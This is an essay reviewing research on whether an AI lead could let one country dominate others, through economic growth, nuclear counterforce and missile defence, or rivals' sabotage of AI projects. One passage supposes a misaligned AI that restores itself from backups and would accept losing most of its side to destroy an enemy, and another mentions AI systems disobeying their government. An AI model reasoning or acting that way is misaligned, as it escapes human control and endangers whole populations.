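The shortage of robots may be the most immediate problem. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that production of most kinds of robot is doubling about every three years on average. Precision reducers, the gearboxes that let robot joints move accurately, currently limit humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year. That limit is about thirty times current output, but Binder's scenario reaches tens of millions of robots within a few years.

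Raw materials look like a weaker limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that using solar panels to increase world energy use a hundredfold would take about 20 billion tons of copper, three times what known and estimated deposits contain. Miners could extract more copper from poorer rock at a higher price. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large price rises would not slow growth much. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Avoiding fossil fuels altogether would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

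Some tasks may be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and Binder calculates that production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. Governments could also refuse construction permits. Binder replies that construction would move to places that allowed it, and that those places would become much richer. This is a good reason to expect an industrial explosion somewhere, but the country that allows it may not have the best AI.

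Other estimates are much lower. A RAND simulation of 2025 to 2045 suggests that embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. That would be remarkable by ordinary standards, but it would do little to give one country control of the others.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Suppose a country produces 25% of the world's output when its growth takes off. The table gives its share under different assumptions. The last row adds RAND's 3.8 percentage points to ordinary growth of 3%.

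| The country's growth | Everyone else's growth | Share after five years | Share after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 3% a year | 90% | Over 99% |
| Doubles every year | 50% a year, through trade and copying | 58% | 86% |
| Doubles every year | 3% for two years, then doubles every year | 56% | 56% |
| 6.8% a year | 3% a year | 29% | 32% |

(The ten-year figures for yearly doubling assume that the country can reach 256 times the whole world's present output, which may not be possible.)

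In the third row, a two-year head start multiplies the country's production by four, but its share stops rising as soon as the others grow equally fast. A three-month head start would raise its share only from 25% to about 28%. Current AI leads are measured in months, so they would not be enough by themselves. The leader would have to keep its rivals from using similar AI for years, or growth would have to favour whoever was already ahead.

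Forethought argues that growth might widen an economic lead. More output pays for more AI and robots, which produce still more output and better technology, so growth speeds up. In its simplified model, output at time *t* is *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is starting output and *k* is a constant. An economy's growth rate is then proportional to its size. If two countries that don't trade start with 60% and 40% of output, and the larger one initially grows at a rate of 60% a year, its share reaches 69% after one year and 86% after a year and a half, even without a lead in AI. The formula gives infinite output soon afterwards, so it can only describe growth before physical limits take hold.

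If all other countries trade freely with each other, a country with 25% of world output faces a combined economy three times its size, and the others pull ahead. A country therefore needs more than half of world output for this argument to work in its favour. Forethought considers this plausible for the United States, because a gain like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would raise the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, but each ally would have to worry about being in the next group left behind.

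Copying is a more serious obstacle. American AI companies could earn a great deal by having their AI direct workers in existing factories, most of which are abroad. If American AI helps a German factory build robots, those robots and any robots they build are in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought thinks a small group that had seized power might do so, as might an American-led bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian countries. A commenter on Forethought's article expects that leaks and spying may decline once AI does the research, but foreign engineers can still take apart any robot they buy and try to copy it.

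*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulated thousands of contests between a leading economy and a following one. The gap tended to close in about a fifth of them. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years in 39% to 62% of the contests, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. These percentages are not real-world odds, because Sytsma drew the strength of each effect at random from a wide range, and about five-eighths of the range for technology assumed that a lead reinforces itself. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps.

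A single company would find it harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought imagines one that owns $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals match its AI. To overtake everyone else's $400 trillion in that time, it would have to double its capital every month. At one doubling a year, it would need almost nine years, and governments would be able to see its factories multiplying.

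### The best AI and the most factories

The country with the best AI might still fall behind in industrial growth. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan describes Chinese policymakers and companies as more focused on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world than on reaching AGI. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that authoritarian governments may be able to reinvest more of their economies' output and may be more willing to ignore environmental rules. By Binder's figures, an automated economy that reinvested everything would grow 32-fold in five years, compared with eightfold for one that reinvested half. No country would reinvest everything, but differences in reinvestment could easily outweigh a few months' lead in AI.

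AGI could also reduce a country's power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from an American think tank, offers a framework for explaining how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence. A country could gain from new weapons and still end up weaker if its AI systems disobeyed it or if mass unemployment brought down its government, and counting only the leading country's factories and weapons would leave out these losses.

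So far, AI has raised investment more clearly than productivity. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software was only 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth (Fortune, 2025). He thought that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and the resulting growth in other sectors might have made up about half of what the boom added.

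CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds little sign that technology has made the American economy more productive. Output per hour grew about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but productivity measured across labour and capital together grew only 0.07% after an adjustment for how hard people and equipment were working. A country can therefore lead in AI and spend enormous sums on it without yet becoming much more productive. These figures are weak evidence about a fully automated economy, however, because robots still do little of the physical work.

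### Control without a war

A country whose economy far outgrew the others could make resistance hopeless without attacking anyone. If it had 90% of world output and spent 3% of its income on weapons, all other countries together would have to spend 27% of theirs to match it. If it had 99%, the same 3% would be almost three times everything the others produced. Its rivals might never have a clear moment to object, because each year's change would look like economic growth and break no treaty.

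A country with a temporary AI lead could also claim resources that nobody owns yet. Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If the country used its lead to take most of the rest, it could stay ahead after others had copied its technology.

Economic superiority is not the same as control, and Sytsma explicitly separates the two. A country with 1% of world output can keep governing itself until someone forces it to stop, and forcing it could be very dangerous if it has nuclear weapons. To gain control, the leader would have to use its wealth to threaten other countries, buy their cooperation or make them dependent on it.

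Others could withhold things the leader needs, including minerals, factory capacity and specialised equipment such as chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. Forethought considers a break in trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, and if all sides suffered equally, the leader's share would not change. To work, an embargo therefore has to hurt the leader more than those imposing it and start before the leader can make the withheld goods itself.

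Sytsma tested a similar response, in which the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains once the leader's income is five times its own. When the leader's advantage came from investment and wider use of AI, medium-strength restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of cases. When better AI was speeding up AI progress, they prevented it in only 6% of cases, and strong restrictions in only 12%. Restricting access earlier generally worked better.

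MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Both measures would make it harder for one country to do without the rest. Observers could judge whether a leading country is that independent by checking whether it can build and repair its own chip factories, power stations and robots without imports. Its share of world GDP could be misleading, because goods become cheap when machines make them in huge quantities. American farming, for example, became vastly more productive over the twentieth century but shrank to less than 1% of GDP.

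## Whether the leader can escape retaliation

A country that produced 99% of the world's goods could still lose its biggest cities within an hour of attacking a nuclear power. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave the example of North Korea in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they have little success coercing it. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence.

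A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack. Under mutual assured destruction, each of two countries could devastate the other with a second strike, so neither gains by striking first. Disputes between them depend less on strength than on how much risk of nuclear war each will accept. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but Russia can respond to pressure on anything it cares about enough by raising that risk. The threat protects a country's territory and government much better than its lesser interests, but a country that can make it credibly is not under anyone's total control.

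The threat of retaliation works only if enough weapons survive the attack, leaders can and will order their use, the weapons reach their targets, and the attacker cares about the damage. An attacker could remove one of these conditions completely or weaken several.

### Finding the weapons

Countries protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, as in concrete missile silos, or by hiding them on submarines and trucks. In 2017 the political scientists Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology was undermining both methods. More accurate missiles can destroy silos more reliably, and better sensors make hidden weapons easier to find. (Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities.)

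AI could help an attacker most with the search for missile trucks and submarines. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. Software that picked out missile trucks in this data would greatly reduce the area an attacker had to search. To find submarines, AI could combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites.

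AI might also make the sensors cheaper. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) looked at the accounts of two rocket companies. Research and development took 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales took another 21% or 22%. Most of that is office work that AI could do, so a leader might be able to afford far more surveillance satellites and underwater drones than anyone can now.

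Faster science could cause trouble for weapons that take decades to build. *AI and International Security*, a paper by Jason Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI, supposes that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, the science would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retired.

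Nuclear submarines are still so hard to detect that they sometimes collide. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers mostly have to listen for them, which is getting harder as submarines become quieter and the ocean becomes noisier. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that found all but one could still suffer a catastrophe. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

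From the 1960s to the 1980s, though, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. It never came close to being able to destroy them all at once, but the Soviets were slow to adapt, and a future government might be too.

The side that is hiding can also use AI. Geist and Blumenthal's *Military Deception* (2019) argues that technologies of misdirection are beating the technologies that promised an all-seeing military. The hider can also use low-tech methods, such as decoy trucks and netting over roads. Decoys only have to make the attacker doubt that it has found everything, so they can work without fooling it every time.

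An attacker would have fewer hidden weapons to find if it struck by surprise in peacetime. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, notes that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers at known bases, and that most countries have only some of their missile submarines at sea. Governments could reduce this weakness fairly quickly by sending out more of both, if they realised they needed to.

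### Ordering a reply

A country cannot retaliate with its surviving missiles if nobody can order their launch. The American system for nuclear command and communications has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command posts. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to interfere with such a system, perhaps by delaying a response while the attacker hunts for the remaining weapons. AI would help less against command bunkers 700 metres underground, because the difficulty is destroying them rather than finding them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, also suggest that simple, old technology may resist interference by AI.

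Some countries have prepared to retaliate even if their government is dead. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister, which they are to open if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the country lost its leaders.

An attacker could not safely test its cyberweapons on the real networks, because a test might look like the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would have to build a copy of the networks to test on, and secrecy would limit how accurate the copy could be.

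The attacked government might also be able to retaliate but choose not to. Pimpale thinks that accurate missiles with small warheads could cut the death toll of a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. That would make the strike easier to order. It might also discourage retaliation, because a government that had lost most of its weapons but kept its cities would know that firing the rest could get those cities destroyed.

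The leader could also make a series of small demands instead of launching a single shocking attack. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, describes demands that are each too minor to justify nuclear war, combined with AI propaganda to persuade the rival's elite that resistance is hopeless. This could work for some time, but nobody can reliably predict which demand would provoke retaliation. The rival's own AI advisers might also help its leaders see through the propaganda.

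### The arithmetic of near-certainty

Suppose a country could retaliate with 200 weapons, and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, whether before launch or in flight. For example, an attacker that destroys 90% on the ground and intercepts 90% of the rest stops 99% overall.

On average, two weapons would arrive. If each weapon's outcome is independent of the others, the chance that none arrives is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. The table gives this chance for other cases.

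| Weapons available for the reply | Each stopped with probability 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

To be 99% sure that none of the 200 arrived, the attacker would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 20,000. Small nuclear arsenals are much easier to defeat, which is one reason an AI lead threatens North Korea more than Russia.

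These figures depend heavily on each weapon failing or getting through independently of the others. If the weapons instead all failed together or all got through together, the attacker could still stop 99% on average, but it would have a 99% chance of escaping unharmed and a 1% chance of being hit by all 200. An attacker can therefore learn very little about its risk from an average success rate.

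A hidden flaw could also lower the average interception rate. Suppose the defence normally stops each weapon with probability 0.999, but there is a 5% chance that a flaw disables it entirely. The flaw reduces the chance of escaping unharmed only from 82% to 78%, but it raises the average number of weapons that get through from 0.2 to about ten.

Adding interceptors does not make up for warheads that the defence fails to track. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) gives the chance of destroying a warhead as *P* × [1 − (1 − *k*)^*n*], where *P* is the chance that the defence tracks the warhead and recognises it, *k* is the chance that one interceptor hits, and *n* is the number fired at that warhead. Four interceptors per warhead, each with an 80% chance of hitting, would destroy 99.8% of the warheads the defence tracked. If it tracked only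 95% of them, it could not destroy more than 95%, however many interceptors it fired.

Shared flaws have affected the American system for intercepting long-range missiles. *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* (Grego, 2014) describes a test that failed in 2010 because workers had left out a small part. A near-repeat then failed because vibrations from the interceptor's thrusters upset its guidance system, a design flaw that the manufacturing mistake had apparently hidden. Retaliatory weapons can share flaws too. Darby, of Sandia National Laboratories, studied how ageing could make many nuclear weapons fail from a common cause, but an attacker would be reckless to count on such a failure.

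Testing could reveal some of these problems, but confirming a very high success rate takes many tests. For 95% confidence that a defence works at least 99.9% of the time, it would have to pass about 3,000 independent, realistic tests without a failure. By mid-2014 the American system had attempted 17 interceptions, all in tests that engineers had scripted to collect data, and Grego counts eight as successes. AI could run millions of simulations, but any mistake in the model of the enemy's weapons would affect all of them.

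Wars produce surprises that tests miss. Wilkening estimates that each Patriot interceptor had only a 9% to 25% chance of hitting its target in the 1991 Gulf War, and possibly less. Earlier estimates were far higher. Iraq's missiles broke up and swerved because they were badly made, not because Iraq had designed them to evade Patriots.

### Whether AI could make defence affordable

According to Pimpale, the United States has only 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each about 55% likely to hit. Firing four at each missile would give a 96% chance of hitting it if the interceptors failed independently, but eleven missiles would use up the whole supply. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) found that an official claim of effectiveness in the "high 90s" relied on firing four interceptors per target.

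President Trump announced a much larger system, the Golden Dome, in May 2025. Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle* reports that he put the cost at $175 billion and promised to have it working before the end of his term. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* reports that the American Physical Society expects the existing system to provide reliable protection within 15 years only against the simplest attacks by a few relatively unsophisticated missiles.

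Cost is a large part of the problem. Pimpale asks how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, but AI reduces the interceptor's price to $100,000. If an attacker launched 200 missiles, each carrying one warhead and nine convincing decoys, firing four interceptors at every object would take 8,000 interceptors. These would cost $80 billion at the old price and $800 million at the new one.

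Pimpale thinks a superpower with much better AI could afford about 100,000 interceptors in space. It would need many because satellites keep moving, so only a few are near a given launch site at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts the number needed to reliably destroy a single North Korean missile at more than 1,600. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop other weapons, such as Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing.

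### How much damage is too much

Losing two cities would be the worst day in almost any country's history, but losing twenty would be much worse. Nuclear strategists disagree about how much this difference matters. Winter-Levy says that many academics think it hardly matters, because an attacker that destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would still face devastating retaliation from the rest. The American government has long thought that limiting the damage is worthwhile and makes its threats more believable.

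Lieber and Press want the United States to improve its ability to destroy enemy weapons. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) reject the case for seeking nuclear superiority. Better AI cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on how many cities a leader would risk losing, which is a political question.

A misaligned AI might weigh the threat of retaliation very differently from a president. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that an AI could restore destroyed copies of itself from backups. It might accept losing 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything and the surviving 1% could rebuild. Such an AI would not need to stop nearly every weapon, but it would need enough machinery or people left to recover.

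Human rulers could also become harder to deter. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening an attacker's citizens, so it depends on the attacker valuing them. According to the essay, rulers may care less about protecting civilians once machines do the work and the rulers themselves are safe.

### How fast the advantage would have to come

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence would overcome these obstacles. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which he calls the military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He expects superhuman hacking, billions of drones, better sensors and robot factories that could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He also thinks a lead of only months could be decisive.

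Months seem too short to build most of what the leader would need to escape retaliation. Pimpale, who takes the danger seriously, estimates that a country with a big enough AI lead would need two to five years to develop the ability to disarm its rivals. The leader would have to hold its rivals back throughout, as it would to outgrow the rest of the world, and they would be able to see the satellites and interceptors going up.

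Software could improve much faster and in secret. Winter-Levy notes that a country might suddenly get much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects, and its rivals might not know. He thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened countries adapt. He and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could create dangerous periods in which a country's weapons are vulnerable.

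Even then, somebody would have to trust the AI enough to act. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe that an AI system had found every Chinese nuclear weapon, and whether he would risk the country on that belief without a full rehearsal. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has argued that some of the technical problems may be impossible for even extremely advanced AI to compute, but Winter-Levy is not sure he would make so strong a claim.

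The sceptics have the stronger case for leads of today's size. Aschenbrenner's conclusion becomes more plausible if one side's AI improves by decades' worth of research before the other can respond, or if an AI without a president's fears makes the decision.

### What the weaker side can do

The weaker side's simplest response is to build more weapons. In the table, going from 200 to 1,000 weapons cuts the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed from 82% to 37%, even if the attacker stops each weapon with probability 0.999. China was already expanding its arsenal for other reasons. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) expected China to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and the Pentagon projected at least 1,500 by 2035. But if AI made the leader's interceptors cheap enough, the weaker side would run out of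 money first.

Moving weapons more often and adding decoys can be cheap, but some other precautions are dangerous. Trucks that drive faster have more accidents. A government that fears losing its weapons may plan to launch on warning, or fire when its sensors report incoming missiles, before any have landed. It may also let junior officers order a launch. Both measures help preserve the second strike but make it easier to start a nuclear war by mistake. Automating more of the decision could add to the danger. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that AI makes nuclear decisions faster, harder to understand and subject to algorithmic bias.

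A weaker nuclear power's most valuable asset may be its own AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence mostly gives a country time, which helps only if the country can use it to improve its AI and weapons. On this view, the United States probably could not disarm China, which has a strong AI industry. Russia has many more warheads but very little AI, so it could become poorer and weaker until its government collapsed. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or pressure economically.

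AI seems important to whether the leader can escape retaliation, but old weapons may matter more than that suggests. A country can fall decades behind economically and still have a few submarines that nobody can find. It could also buy AI or borrow it from an ally, as Russia might from China.

Agreements could help too. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms negotiator, warned that sensors and data analysis might expose submarines and mobile missiles. She suggested strengthening deterrence, relying more on defences, or negotiating to keep second strikes viable. Pimpale doubts that the leader would accept limits that mainly help its rival. But the leader might have a reason to accept them if its rival would otherwise be frightened and ready to launch on warning.

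Countries can also prepare for a rival to get AGI first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter enemy weapons that use AI. A weaker country could try to sabotage the leader's AI projects, though this could start a war.

### Countries and people without nuclear weapons

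Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and many of those that feel threatened rely on an ally that has them. A country that attacked a NATO member might face the American, British and French arsenals together, although Pimpale thinks it unclear whether Britain and France would fight for the United States. Alliances offer less protection if the danger comes from the strongest ally. If the United States took a decisive lead in AI, for example, Germany could not rely on American missiles to protect it from American demands.

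A country without nuclear weapons can also make itself too much trouble to occupy. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. Its opponents won partly because American voters grew tired of sending soldiers, so an occupier that could send robots instead might be willing to stay longer.

Ordinary citizens have no nuclear deterrent against their own government. Their main protection is that the government needs their cooperation, and automation could end that need. A small group that seized power in a nuclear state would also control its missiles, so foreign governments would be very reluctant to risk nuclear war to remove it.

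### Signs that deterrence is failing

A country could best test whether it can still retaliate by having its most capable AI try to find the country's own submarines and mobile launchers and break into a copy of its command network. A failed search would be only mildly reassuring, because a rival might have better AI or better sensors. If the search found everything, the country would need to change its defences quickly.

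Outsiders can watch for signs that the leader could escape retaliation, such as tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, large networks of underwater sensors, and missile defences that repeatedly succeed in unscripted tests against many missiles and realistic decoys. Israel's Iron Dome reportedly stops 80% to 90% of the short-range rockets it faces, but that is much weaker evidence because long-range nuclear missiles are far harder to stop.

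Governments may also reveal their fears by putting missiles on higher alert, sending more submarines to sea or giving commanders more freedom to launch. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* stresses that countries respond to their beliefs about technological progress as well as to the progress itself, so these moves are ambiguous. Even a mistaken belief that deterrence is failing could start a war.

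The clearest sign that the leader can escape retaliation would be a nuclear power giving up territory or control of its own government under pressure it would once have answered with a nuclear threat. By then it would probably be too late to restore the balance, so governments need to review their nuclear forces whenever AI improves substantially. Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend including AI experts in those reviews, because nuclear experts often don't follow the latest AI and AI developers know little about nuclear weapons.

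## Whether rivals stop the leader first

A country that needs several years to build a missile shield remains vulnerable to its rivals' weapons during that time. The rivals can see at least some of what it is building, and they may choose a preventive attack, which means attacking now because they expect to be weaker later.

### Why fear can start a conflict early

Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" to mean the United States using a decisive advantage from AI to threaten other countries' survival, which may be what foreign governments fear most from American AI. This fear could cause a war even if such an advantage turned out to be technically impossible.

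Suppose a country rates the harm from trampling at 100 and the harm from a preventive war at 10. If the war were certain to remove the danger, the country would do better to fight once it put the chance of trampling above 10%. Patell and Guest list three things the country might doubt: whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether the United States would use it for trampling. If the country thinks each is 50% likely, given the ones before, the total chance is 12.5% and it attacks. If American promises reduce the last figure to 30%, the total falls to 7.5% and the country doesn't attack.

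Sabotage does less harm than war to the rival that attempts it, so it makes sense at much lower levels of fear. If being trampled would be a loss of 100 for the rival, and breaking into a data centre is a loss of 1 but removes half the danger, the break-in is worth doing whenever the chance of trampling is above 2%. Promises that are good enough to prevent a war may therefore do little to prevent sabotage.

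The leader might also attack its rivals. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* analyses three scenarios and finds that war is unlikely, but that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes how a leader could make its lead permanent by using threats or force to shut down every other AI programme.

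### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each major power would know that the others could wreck its AI projects, so none would dare try for total superiority.

A rival would begin by watching the leader, mainly for a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that security at most AI companies is lax enough for well-resourced countries to access their information.

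The rival would then warn the leader which activities it would not tolerate and how it would escalate. If the leader carried on, the rival might secretly sabotage training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally destroy data centres or attack targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes even more extreme steps, such as killing leading researchers or setting off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics across the United States.

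MAIM relies on stopping the leader's project before it succeeds, rather than on retaliating after an attack, as nuclear deterrence does. The saboteur doesn't have to admit responsibility, because the leader loses the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja think this could work for some years because the biggest data centres are hard to hide, the supply chain for AI chips is fragile, and protecting everything would slow the leader down. They hope countries would use the time to set up inspections that all sides could trust.

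Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold. The chance that China attacks this seriously but the United States does not back down is about 17%. These figures are one researcher's guesses, but they show why rivals could be likely to act without being likely to stop the leader.

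### Would rivals know when to act?

Deterrence depends on both sides being able to tell when a line has been crossed. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. AI research has no obvious equivalent.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why it is hard to set a line at which rivals should act against the leader. A rival that waits until AI research is fully automated may have too little time left to respond. Any earlier line would also cover a lot of ordinary commercial work, since a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. The speed-up that AI gives researchers is also likely to grow smoothly, so the leader can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

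Inspections would help, but MIRI notes a circular problem. Rivals are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, yet they need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague red line can still deter. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has tested that limit by taking down its power grid. Small acts of sabotage could also show the leader that it had gone too far. They say most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act.

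Vague red lines work best for things that nobody does by accident, such as blacking out another country's power grid. AI companies improve their models all the time, so the leader could easily cross a vague line without realising it, and its rivals could miss it too.

### Would sabotage be enough?

Most sabotage would delay an AI project without ending it. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last undamaged copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected, according to MIRI. In the war games the MIRI author has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, and both continue at a slower pace.

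A delay helps some rivals more than others. If China is three months behind and sets the United States back six months, China moves three months ahead, unless the United States does the same to China. Russia has very little AI of its own, so delaying the leader would mostly postpone Russia's problem. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in this position might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

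The leader might also see no reason to give in. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a country loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the leader would still have to spend heavily on protection, and that threats aimed at the most dangerous methods could push it towards safer ones. Their answer seems right for a company or government that can do well with slower progress, but a government that expects to lose everything by coming second would be much harder to deter.

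Such a government could move its chips underground or spread training across many sites. Delaney thinks this would take so much time and money that China might catch up. China could also claim to have planted hidden flaws in American models, and the United States might then be afraid to use those models in weapons. But hiding AI development may get easier, because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI*, better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers go beyond today's best AI without enormous data centres. Sabotage can therefore delay AI development but probably can't hold it back permanently.

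### Theft and the reasons to race

A rival that can steal the leader's model has less need to destroy it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security on which AI companies generally reach level two or three. Only level five would keep out a major state that made the theft a top priority, and the companies are very unlikely to reach even level four within a few months.

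Better security protects a lead, but it can also make rivals more frightened. If they can no longer steal the model or see what it can do, they may resort to missile strikes. Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who favours mutual deterrence should not want companies to reach security level five. This would be an uncomfortable policy, because weak security can also allow theft by people no government wants to have the model.

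Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use rough scores to compare racing to AGI with holding back. Only the order of the scores matters.

| What a country does | Usual view: rival holds back | Usual view: rival races | Revised view: rival holds back | Revised view: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

One analysis lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because threats such as theft, sabotage and missile strikes make a decisive lead less likely. It lowers the score for a race between two countries from 2 to 1 because such a race raises the risk of accidents, misuse and war. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

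By the paper's own scores, though, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Holding back would score higher only if the threat of sabotage pushed the score for racing alone below 3, and then only for a country that expected its rival to hold back too. The paper's stronger point is that a country that races makes its rivals less likely to hold back, because it gives them a reason to race too.

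### The danger of escalation

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and that a misunderstanding could start a war. If one side reached superintelligence before the other attacked, it might be able to block the attack.

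Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if AI makes computer systems much more secure, cyberattacks would stop working and missiles might be the only threat left. A country might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame deterrence for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. Frightened countries might attack anyway, and with less warning, if nobody had discussed what would provoke them. They recommend inspections and agreed steps of escalation, and the original proposal would also put data centres far from cities. These measures would make attacks less deadly and mistakes less likely, but a public policy of attacking first could still make every government more nervous.

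Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also make those projects, and society in general, better able to survive an attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when a country could take over. If he is wrong, the protection that prevents a reckless attack could also shield a leader about to gain total control.

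### Can the leader promise not to trample anyone?

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could convince its rivals that it would not trample them even if it could. They call this strategy restraint. They recommend it for America's own sake, since a war with a country like China would do the United States severe harm even if it was likely to win.

The promise of restraint would have to hold after the United States had become far more powerful, and possibly after different people had taken charge. In the model, an aggressive government compares the gain from dominating its rival with the penalty for breaking its word. If dominance is worth 100 and the penalty is 30, it still gains 70, so it will promise restraint, wait until it is strong enough and then attack. The penalty has to be at least 100 to stop it. Spending 30 in advance to show goodwill doesn't help, because the money is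 gone whether or not the government later attacks. An aggressive government would also pay it to keep its rivals from attacking first.

Most of the ordinary penalties for breaking a promise would also shrink. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other governments usually punish a country that breaks its promises by refusing to deal with it later, but a country with a decisive advantage might not need their cooperation.

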